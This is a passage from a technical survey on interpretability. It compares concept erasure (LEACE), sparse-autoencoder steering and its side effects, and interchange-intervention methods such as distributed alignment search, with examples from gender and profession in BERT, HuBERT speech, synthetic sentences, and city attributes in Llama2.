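3. Multiply by P, which keeps only the component along those directions.
4. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

With two groups, LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference between their averages, but it uses the activation's projection onto another direction to calculate how much to subtract. The earlier text with two units of "cat" and one of "happy" has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Suppose that the two features are uncorrelated and that each is measured relative to its average. LEACE calculates the two units of "cat" from the projection onto (0.8, −0.6) and subtracts twice the "cat" vector, 2 × (1, 0). This leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is one unit of "happy".

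Ordinary ablation along (0.8, −0.6) instead leaves (1.32, 1.76), or 2.2 units of "happy". The extra 1.2 units come from "cat", so a new classifier could still use them to detect cats. Repeated projection needs many rounds for the same reason. Each round removes the direction that is best for reading the concept, which is generally not the direction in which the groups' averages differ.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to gender in the biographies. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original activations to 77.3% on the edited ones, and the typical gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Erasing gender by this standard therefore did not stop the classifier from treating men and women differently.

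LEACE can also remove concepts that need more than one direction. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions, whereas repeated projection removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. They then erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. A cruder eraser, which ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, so anyone using it alone would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

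LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser. Non-linear classifiers can often still recover the concept, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes preventing this as largely an open problem. The later layers of a network are also non-linear, so the network may still be able to use the erased concept. The guarantee also doesn't protect other concepts. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit, but even that can damage something that lies along the same direction.

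### Two subspaces for one concept

Naowarat and colleagues used four measures to compare methods for finding concept subspaces. Two measure how well a subspace contains its own concept. Retention is a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the part of the activation inside the gender subspace, and leakage is its accuracy from the part outside. The other two concern a second concept, profession. Purity, introduced earlier, is a classifier's error rate at predicting profession from the part inside the gender subspace, and interference is its error rate from the part that remains after gender is removed.

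They found the subspaces on one set of biographies, trained the classifiers on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives their results for gender in percent. The "logistic regression" column uses the direction along which an ordinary linear classifier measures gender.

| Measure | Logistic regression | LEACE | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Leakage | 98.7 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
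| Purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference | 25.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 |

The ideal values come from classifiers that take the whole activation as input and from constant guesses. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common profession is wrong 70.0% of the time. Retention slightly exceeds its ideal because classifiers with fewer inputs can generalize better.

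Logistic regression and LEACE each find a single direction that predicts gender almost perfectly. A new classifier still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after the logistic regression direction is removed, but with only 58.6% accuracy after the LEACE direction is removed. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the representation contains redundancy, because two distinct subspaces can each carry all the gender information that a linear classifier can extract.

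A third method, linear discriminant analysis, helps explain why. With two groups, it measures the same coordinate as LEACE and has the same retention, 99.3%. But removing the component along its measuring direction leaves 99.0% leakage, because the groups' averages still differ in other directions, as in the cat example. How much gender information remains depends on which direction the researcher subtracts, even if the measurement is the same.

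It is therefore misleading to speak of "the" gender direction in BERT without saying how someone found it. Either direction can detect gender, but only the LEACE direction comes close to removing it. A claim about geometry, such as that gender is at right angles to profession, may hold for one direction and fail for another that detects gender equally well. Naowarat and colleagues recommend checking that a concept's subspace has both high retention and low leakage before drawing conclusions about the concept's geometry.

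The high purity of the gender directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single number can hardly distinguish 28 professions, and a random direction also had a purity of 70.0%. The low interference is more informative. Removing gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession by only 1.2 percentage points. By the definition of structural entanglement used here, gender is not entangled with profession for reading, since gender can be read from one direction that carries almost no information about profession.

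Gender and profession look less separate in the reverse comparison. A classifier given only the profession subspace that LEACE found got gender wrong 26.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for a constant guess. Removing that subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. So whether two concepts look separate can depend on which one the researcher removes and how many dimensions it takes up.

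Like other probes, the four measures don't show whether BERT uses the information. Methods that find a subspace by intervening on a model address that question, as a later case about cities shows.

### Sounds and speakers

Naowarat and colleagues also studied HuBERT, a model that turns recorded speech into activations, using two concepts that would ideally be separable. One was the phone, which is the speech sound, out of 39 possible, in a fraction of a second of audio, and the other was the speaker. The researchers found a subspace for each concept from recordings of 40 people and tested both subspaces on 40 others.

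With LEACE, the phone subspace retained 82.6% accuracy, close to the 87.8% for the full activation. Phone leakage was 29.6%, well above the 7.8% for a constant guess but far below the leakage with logistic regression. Removing phones hardly affected speaker recognition. The speaker subspace did much worse, retaining 48.9% accuracy compared with a possible 79.9%, and its leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing.

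Part of the difficulty is that phones form a fixed set, while every new speaker may sound different in a new way. When the researchers found the subspace from the same speakers they tested it on, it contained speaker identity almost perfectly. They then used 1,172 other speakers and varied the size of the subspace:

| Dimensions (of 768) | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Phone error inside | Phone error outside |
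|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

A subspace large enough to contain nearly all the speaker information also contains enough phone information to make phones easy to read. At 500 dimensions, the subspace takes up about two-thirds of the activation space, yet removing it only moderately reduces how well phones can be read, so much of the phone information must be present both inside and outside it. These methods found no compact subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT, so the argument for explaining networks with subspaces may not apply to open-ended concepts.

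### The direction also changes with depth

The biography results come from a single layer. Two papers by an independent researcher, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) and its companion, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), track how concepts change from one layer to the next. The second paper covers 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency, in 29 language models. Each concept has about 250 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence expresses the concept and the other usually doesn't.

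At every layer, Henry finds the concept's direction in the usual way, by subtracting one set's average from the other's. Dividing the length of this difference by the typical spread within each set gives a score for how well the layer separates the sets. Plotted against depth, the score often has several peaks. Henry cuts the curve at the low points between the peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone, meaning a range of layers over which the concept forms.

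The direction changed a lot between the first and last layers of a zone. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285 across all 493 combinations of concept and model, and the cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. Sampling noise could produce some of this difference, so Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction separately from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the mean cosine between these estimates was 0.970. Estimates are probably noisier at the start of a zone than at the layer used for this check, where the concept was clearest, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

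The exact figure also depends on where the zones begin and end, since directions turn less within short zones. Still, the main result is large and appeared in every model. A direction found at layer 10 may represent the same concept poorly at layer 20.

Henry then ablated each concept's direction just after its zones, or at the last layer if a zone ended there. On average, this removed 66.3% of the final-layer separation between the two sets of sentences, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline because they are nearly orthogonal to any given direction. The average also leaves out 21 combinations, mostly in two GPT-2 models, in which ablation did not reduce the separation. The result shows that the direction matters for the measured separation, but Henry did not test whether ablating it changed what the models wrote.

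The separation score can also fall while the information remains. Ablating one direction in GPT-2 reduced a classifier's score on held-out sentences from 0.995 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was about 0.95 before and after ablation. Henry's explanation is that Gemma's concepts are spread over more directions, which makes the average difference hard to estimate from 250 pairs. In Naowarat and colleagues' terms, the Gemma direction has very high leakage.

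The proposed choice of layer has weaker support than the rotation. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* reported that ablating just after a zone removed 32.5 percentage points more separation than ablating at another layer of similar depth. But one side of that comparison had several layers ablated and the other had only one. When Henry matched the number of layers and their depth, ablating at the proposed layers removed more separation in 263 of 493 cases, which is no better than chance. Version 2 withdraws the claim, along with others about model size and architecture. Version 2 of *The Concept Allocation Zone* also retracts some results, and reports that the data did not support its prediction that ablation works best in the middle of a zone. Both papers have the same single author and share data and methods, so neither independently confirms the other.

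Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found related evidence in image classifiers. In *Explaining Explainability*, they studied concept activation vectors, which are directions found by training a linear classifier to separate images that show a concept from random images. Vectors for the same concept at different layers affected the network's output differently. In one model, the vector for a cross shape appeared to support a class at one layer and count against it at the next.

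### When the data ties the concepts together

Nicolson and colleagues also tested what happens when concepts occur together in training. They trained three models on generated images of simple shapes. In the first model's data, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second model's data, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third model's data, red and triangle always occurred together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first model and a small one in the second, and were almost the same in the third. The vectors for red, blue and green pointed partly away from each other, so the vector for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

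This entanglement can produce false explanations. To test whether a class depends on a concept, researchers often count how many of the class's images would get a higher class score after a small push along the concept's vector. In the second model, this test indicated that "striped triangle" depended on red. But the model correctly recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on their colour. The vector for "red" scored highly because it also pointed towards "triangle".

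One response is to estimate all the concepts together. *ICON decomposition* describes a method that estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct output. It first combines the concepts and the output into components that don't overlap, then divides each component's share of the variation among the original concepts. Where two concepts explain the same variation, the method attributes it to the stronger contributor. It also reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which can reveal that an important concept is missing from the list.

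In simulated images where the researchers knew which concepts mattered, ICON's error in the last layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, an ordinary regression method was slightly better. The researchers also tested a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a certain microscope artifact. As they made the artifact more common in test images of melanoma, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it, while ICON attributed less than 1%.

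Joint estimation still needs inputs in which one concept occurs without the other. If red and triangle always occur together, as in the third set of shapes, we can't tell from the data which of them a direction represents, and crediting one is only a convention. ICON also produces shares of importance, which help explain a model but don't provide a way to change it selectively.

Correlation between concepts causes a problem for erasure that better estimation can't fix. Suppose 60% of the women in a set of biographies are nurses, but only 20% of the men. A score for "nurse" that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender, will average 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. A linear classifier can use that difference to predict gender. To erase gender, LEACE has to make the two averages equal, for instance by lowering every woman's score by 0.4. Female nurses then score lower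 on average than male nurses.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two binary concepts are correlated and some linear information about the first survives, no method can hide the second both in the whole population and among people who share a value of the first. This probably helps explain why the gap between the genders grew again when Belrose and colleagues retrained their profession classifier. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an eraser that protects the useful concept while hiding the other from linear classifiers, but He and colleagues show that it can't avoid this conflict either.

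They propose removing only the part of the difference between the averages for men and women that remains among people with the same job. Their version of LEACE keeps the part that arises because men and women have different jobs. In the nursing example, it would leave the averages at 0.6 and 0.2, so the score would still contain as much information about gender as the profession itself does, but female and male nurses would score the same on average.

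He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, trying to predict a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and the information it leaked about the tube within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level, by a preset margin. It needs labels for both concepts, and its guarantee has the same limits as LEACE's on new data and non-linear classifiers.

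## Tense, voice, sentiment and topic: features that detect one concept and move several

In the biographies, gender and profession overlap partly because men and women hold different jobs. Researchers who generate their own text can choose which concepts occur together. Aaron Mueller and colleagues did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* to test whether a feature that detects only one concept also moves only that concept.

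### Sentences with four known labels

The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain, or topic (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence about science. The training set has 382,459 sentences and the test set has 1,007.

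By default, the labels are independent. To correlate two of them, usually science and positive sentiment, the researchers included more training sentences that had both. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1, but always tested on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 million and two billion parameters, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. The ReLU autoencoder is the standard design described earlier. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K largest strengths for each input, here 128, and sets the rest to zero. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences, so its features represent changes from one sentence to another.

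For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe for each of the eleven values, such as "past" or "science". On the middle layer, these probes were almost perfectly accurate for their own value and no better than chance for the other concepts. Each value therefore has a direction that detects it almost exclusively, at least among these four concepts.

### How well the features detect concepts

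Mueller and colleagues scored the autoencoders with four measures from research on disentangled representations. They trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the feature strengths and recorded how important each feature was to each prediction.

| Score | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement | each feature helps to predict only one concept |
| Completeness | a single feature is enough to predict the concept |
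| Informativeness | all the features together predict the concept accurately |
| Explicitness | a simple classifier is enough to do so |

A feature's disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of the feature's importance that belongs to concept j, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a feature that helps to predict only tense scores 1, and one that is equally important for all four scores 0. If 90% of its importance belongs to tense and 10% to voice, it scores 0.77. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the shares of one concept's importance that belong to different features.

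All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When the researchers limited how many features a probe could use, its performance usually levelled off at about ten, though with the ReLU autoencoder it was still improving at 50. Splitting a concept across features also complicates explanations, as a later case about state capitals shows.

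Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, the reason would be that one feature out of ten was too weak to change its concept, not that the feature changed other concepts.

### What happened when the researchers steered

For each value, such as "past", they chose the feature whose strength correlated most closely with it. They encoded an activation, set that feature to five times its highest strength in the training data, and decoded the result. They then added back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had not rebuilt, so that this error would not affect the outcome.

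Because the decoder is linear, changing one feature's strength moves the activation along a single direction. If the researcher raises the strength from 2 to 15, the activation moves by 13 times the feature's decoder direction.

To measure the effects, the researchers used a second set of probes on the model's final layer. These estimate the log-odds of each value, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the value is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each steering run therefore gives a change for all eleven values. Two ratios summarise these changes:

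- **Selectivity** is the size of a feature's effect on its own value, divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of other concepts.
- **Independence** is the size of the effect that a value's own feature has on it, divided by the summed sizes of the effects that other concepts' features have on it.

Suppose steering with the "past" feature raises the log-odds of "past" by 2 and changes the log-odds of the nine voice, sentiment and domain values by a total of 4. The feature's selectivity is 2/4 = 0.5. If steering with the features for those nine values changes the log-odds of "past" by a total of 5, the independence of "past" is 2/5 = 0.4. Neither denominator includes the target effect, so both scores can exceed 1. Changes to other values of the same concept don't count, since "present" has to become less likely when "past" becomes more likely.

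The table gives the mean scores for autoencoders trained with a correlation of only 0.1 between science and positive sentiment, with the highest scores in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
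| Sparse shift | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

Steering did raise the log-odds of the intended values. Even a selectivity of 0.25 means that the effect on the target is about twice the average side effect, because the denominator is the sum of seven to nine side effects. But for most features, the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect.

Correlations in the autoencoders' training data don't explain this. The scores were already low at a correlation of 0.1, and raising it to 0.9 had no consistent effect. The mean selectivity of the Top-K features fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma.

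A likelier reason is that detection depends on the autoencoder's encoder, while steering uses its decoder directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the decoder directions of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature had the wrong one. The autoencoder's scores on two probing benchmarks and one benchmark of automatic feature descriptions stayed the same within noise, but its scores on three benchmarks that involve interventions collapsed. A feature can therefore have a perfect detection score even if its decoder direction has nothing to do with its concept.

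How strongly a feature is steered may also matter. If a concept normally activates about ten features, setting one of them to five times its maximum produces an activation unlike any from ordinary text.

### Adding up the side effects

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the effects of two features add up. If the science feature alone raises the log-odds of science by 3 and the past-tense feature alone lowers them by 0.5, steering with both should raise them by 2.5. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual changes at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum.

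The predictions accounted for almost all the variation in the results, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every combination of model, autoencoder and correlation that the researchers reported. They call two features disjoint when neither changes what the other does, and they stress that disjoint features need not be selective, since each can still affect several concepts.

Some of these R² values are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer, where the probes also measure the result. A linear probe's reading of two vectors added together is always the sum of its readings of each, so a perfect score there is probably little evidence about the network. Combining weak and strong pushes also spreads out the effects, which makes a high R² easier to reach. The ReLU and Top-K results are better evidence because those pushes had to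 pass through half of the network's layers, which are not linear.

Steering with a feature can therefore have side effects on several concepts and still be predictable. A researcher who has steered with each of the eleven features once could forecast the effects of all 55 pairs at the same strength, if additivity holds for all of them as it did for the pairs tested. Such a forecast is only part of an explanation, because it gives the size of a past-tense feature's effect on sentiment but not the reason for it.

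Additivity also suggests a way to remove the side effects. Suppose feature A raises "past" by 2 and "positive" by 1, while feature B raises "past" by 0.5 and "positive" by 2. If the effects also scale with the strength of the push, adding A and subtracting half of B raises "past" by 1.75 and leaves "positive" unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not try this, and the scaling might fail for strong or negative pushes.

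The combination of A and B is also a single direction, so although the tested features moved more than one concept, some other direction may move only one. In the hand game, no combination could change rock alone because the three hands shared a plane, but here eleven values share a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The experiment shows that these autoencoders didn't find directions that move one concept alone, but I don't think it demonstrates structural entanglement in the sense used here.

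### Predicting side effects before steering

Additivity helps only after someone has measured each feature's effects separately. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict those effects without steering. Duan steered with 300 features from each of four models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan measured how consistently it changed the output across different texts, and how many features in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output.

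Duan then used a simple regression to predict the two measurements from statistics available in advance, such as how crowded the space around the feature's decoder direction is and how often the feature is active together with others. These statistics predicted the measurements better than the feature's frequency or typical strength did, although the advantage was less clear in Gemma-2-2B than in the other models.

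The regression was also useful for choosing features. In GPT-2-small, the features it ranked as cleanest were more consistent and less disruptive on new text than those it ranked as messiest. In Llama they were less disruptive but not more consistent, and in Pythia-70M they were reliably better only in consistency. The most informative statistic differed between models, so anyone using the method has to refit it for each one.

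When steering a model, overlap between features can cause side effects for some concepts and strengthen the intended effect for others. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), pushing along a feature with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. When they promote the same behaviour, a smaller push is enough.

The experiments by Mueller and colleagues are narrower than Duan's. They test two small models on sentences from a simple grammar, covering four concepts with a few fixed values each. The probes on the final layer estimate what the model is about to express, but the researchers checked only a few examples of generated text. In one, after they steered Gemma towards science, it continued "Once upon a time," with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder.

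Larger models can show a similar pattern. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, in a 35-billion-parameter model. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering towards one trait also changed others. As with the causal inner product, small cosines were weak evidence that the traits would change separately. The later case on sycophancy covers side effects in chat models in more detail.

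### Features that detect and features that control

Selectivity may also have been low because the researchers steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes.

To score a feature, they project its decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they greatly strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes, with a small adjustment for its rank.

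One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it does nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering with it at the right strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

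Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and features in between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. Choosing a feature because it detects a concept is therefore often a poor way to find one that controls it.

Mueller and colleagues accounted for this by repeating their experiment with features chosen for their influence on the final-layer probes. Steering then had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence fell slightly, so the difference between input and output features doesn't explain the side effects.

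### Comparison with simple baselines

Arad and colleagues were responding to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods. In AxBench, the steered model answers ordinary instructions, and another language model gives each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any rating is low.

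The table compares scores for Gemma-2-9B when researchers intervened at two layers. Prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept, and LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
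| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered features with the original result. Compared with their unfiltered rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable rater could explain why the rerun scored higher than the original. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The other methods' scores cover all the concepts, including the ones that may be hard to steer.

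In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. For several sites, the features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Adding the output score to the selection criteria helped only modestly.

This suggests that some of the poor results came from bad labels rather than from a lack of control. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched common tags, and these may be unusually easy to steer with. They call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

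One could also steer with several features at once, since each concept is spread over many. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest correlation scores was not the best strategy. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction for the concept steered about equally well, so a good selection may need several of them, each representing part of the concept.

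None of these benchmark results settles whether steering changes only the intended concept. AxBench penalises steering that makes the text incoherent or unresponsive, but it doesn't check whether adding one concept also changes the tense or sentiment.

### Do steering vectors contain the matching features?

If autoencoder features are the units that a model uses, a working steering vector for a concept should break down into features for that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of a Gemma-2-2B chat model. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

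Vectors computed directly from activations lined up with some features, but these mostly concerned formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most and were nearly orthogonal to the features for the intended concepts. Listing a steering vector's strongest features therefore doesn't reliably explain what the vector does.

The vectors could still contain the concepts, since the result may come from flaws in the features or their labels. A label based on the text that activates a feature may identify an input feature, while an effective steering vector relies on output features. Standard autoencoders also learn to reconstruct whole activations, and a steering vector is a different kind of input from those.

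*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained directly on steering vectors. Its decoder has no constant term, so each rebuilt vector is purely a combination of dictionary entries. The dictionary fits the vectors it is meant to explain, but the researchers still have to work out what its entries mean.

### Steering with a subspace instead of a feature

A single feature may be too narrow for a concept such as "animals", which has many possible values. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of representing six such concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models.

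They picked random points from each representation and mixed them into the activation while the model continued a neutral prompt. A good representation of "animals" should make the model write only about animals, but about many different ones. This tests whether the representation excludes other concepts and covers the whole of its own.

Affine subspaces worked more reliably than single directions and covered more of each concept. An affine subspace is a subspace shifted away from the origin by a fixed vector, here the average activation for examples of the concept. Subspaces without the shift did worse, and much of the advantage came from the shift rather than the choice of directions within the subspace. No method consistently did better than prompting.

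These results support steering with more than a direction alone, but they are weaker evidence that the extra dimensions matter. The shift is a single vector that moves the model towards the concept in general. The directions within the subspace would distinguish a dog from a horse, and choosing them well made less difference.

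## Facts about cities: finding a subspace by intervention

In the previous case, researchers chose features first and measured their side effects afterwards. They can also first specify which effects an intervention should and shouldn't have, then search for a subspace that meets those requirements. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such searches. It covers five kinds of entity, including verbs and Nobel laureates, but cities are the easiest to follow. Llama2-7B can state a city's country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. The activation at the last token of the city's name has 4,096 numbers and carries information about all six attributes. The task is to change one attribute without changing the other five.

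### Moving Paris to Asia

Suppose a researcher thinks that some part of the activation carries the continent. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base ("Paris is in the continent of") and a source ("Tokyo is a large city"):

1. Run the model on the source and save the activation for "Tokyo" at one layer.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same layer, and replace the chosen part of the activation for "Paris" with the same part from "Tokyo".
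3. Let the later layers finish, and read the next word.

If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the part carries the continent. The researcher then makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the part carries the language too.

The sentence about Tokyo doesn't contain a question, so the swap tests what the model stores about the city, not an answer it is about to give. The model itself also produced the inserted values, unlike those used to steer a feature at five times its maximum. But the combination of Tokyo's continent values with the rest of the Paris representation may still be new to the model.

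### When a part of a network plays the role of a variable

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. A researcher writes a simple model of how the network might solve a task and matches each named variable in the model to a part of the network. The match is good if swapping that part has the effect the simple model predicts.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition. Its simple model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for the carried 1. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the first sum receives the carry of the second, the simple model outputs 32 instead of 42. If swapping part of the network's activation on the first sum for the same part from the second also produces 32, that is evidence that the part plays the role of the carry. Interchange intervention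 accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the simple model's.

Unlike a probe, this test shows that the later layers use the information. A hypothesis can also fail the test. For the carry, none of the five methods in the benchmark scored above 44% in Gemma-2-2B or 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. The models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures.

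For cities, the simple model has one variable for each attribute, and the question determines which variable it reads. It therefore predicts that changing the continent does not affect answers about language.

### Distributed alignment search

The researcher still has to find the right part of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns it from the swaps. The steps below use the two activations from the first section, with (2, 1) as the base and (1, 3) as the source.

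1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k, and start with a random rotation of the activation space. A rotation describes the same activations along new axes without changing any lengths or angles.
2. Rotate both activations. If the new axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the base becomes (2, −1) and the source (3, 1).
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source. With k = 1, this gives (3, −1).
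4. Rotate back, which gives (2.6, 1.8), and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's output with the answer that the simple model predicts, and adjust the rotation slightly to make that answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat this for many pairs, then test the subspace on inputs that played no part in the training.

Only the first k axes matter, so in practice Huang and colleagues learn just those. If W is the matrix whose rows are the k axes, the new activation is

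h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. WᵀW projects an activation onto the subspace, so the formula keeps everything in the base that lies outside the subspace and takes the rest from the source.

Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer. Nothing stops it from choosing a subspace that carries the language as well as the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which minimises

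L = L_cause + (1/5) Σ L_iso.

L_cause is small when the model gives the source city's value for the target attribute. Each of the other five attributes has its own L_iso, which is small when the model still gives the base city's value for that attribute.

DAS uses the same axes to measure what it takes from the source and to write it into the base, which can make concepts look more entangled than they are. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", suppose the base has two units of "cat" and one of "happy", while the source has no "cat" and three units of "happy". A swap along (1, 0) leaves "happy" unchanged but only reduces "cat" to 1.2 units, when it should be zero. A swap along (0.8, −0.6) brings "cat" to zero but raises "happy" to 2.2. Measuring along (0.8, −0.6) and writing along (1, 0), as LEACE does, would bring "cat" to zero and leave "happy" unchanged. So if DAS fails to separate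 two attributes, a less restricted intervention might still succeed.

### Scores on cities

Huang and colleagues report two percentages. Cause is how often a swap makes the model answer with the source city's value for the target attribute. Isolation is how often the swap leaves the model's answer about another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The table shows averages over the six attributes, for cities not used to fit the methods.

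| Method | Cause | Isolation | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Neurons | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Neurons, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. The adversarial probe is an erasure method related to those in the biographies case. "Neurons" means single coordinates of the activation, which the method selects by learning a mask.

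An intervention that did nothing would score nearly 100% on isolation and nearly zero on cause, for a mean of about 50. By that standard, the autoencoder's features were barely useful, and principal components were worse than leaving the model alone. This may be partly because the researchers trained a classifier to predict each attribute and kept the features it relied on, and features that detect a concept often have little control over it. The methods trained on the outcomes of swaps had an advantage, since the benchmark scores those same outcomes.

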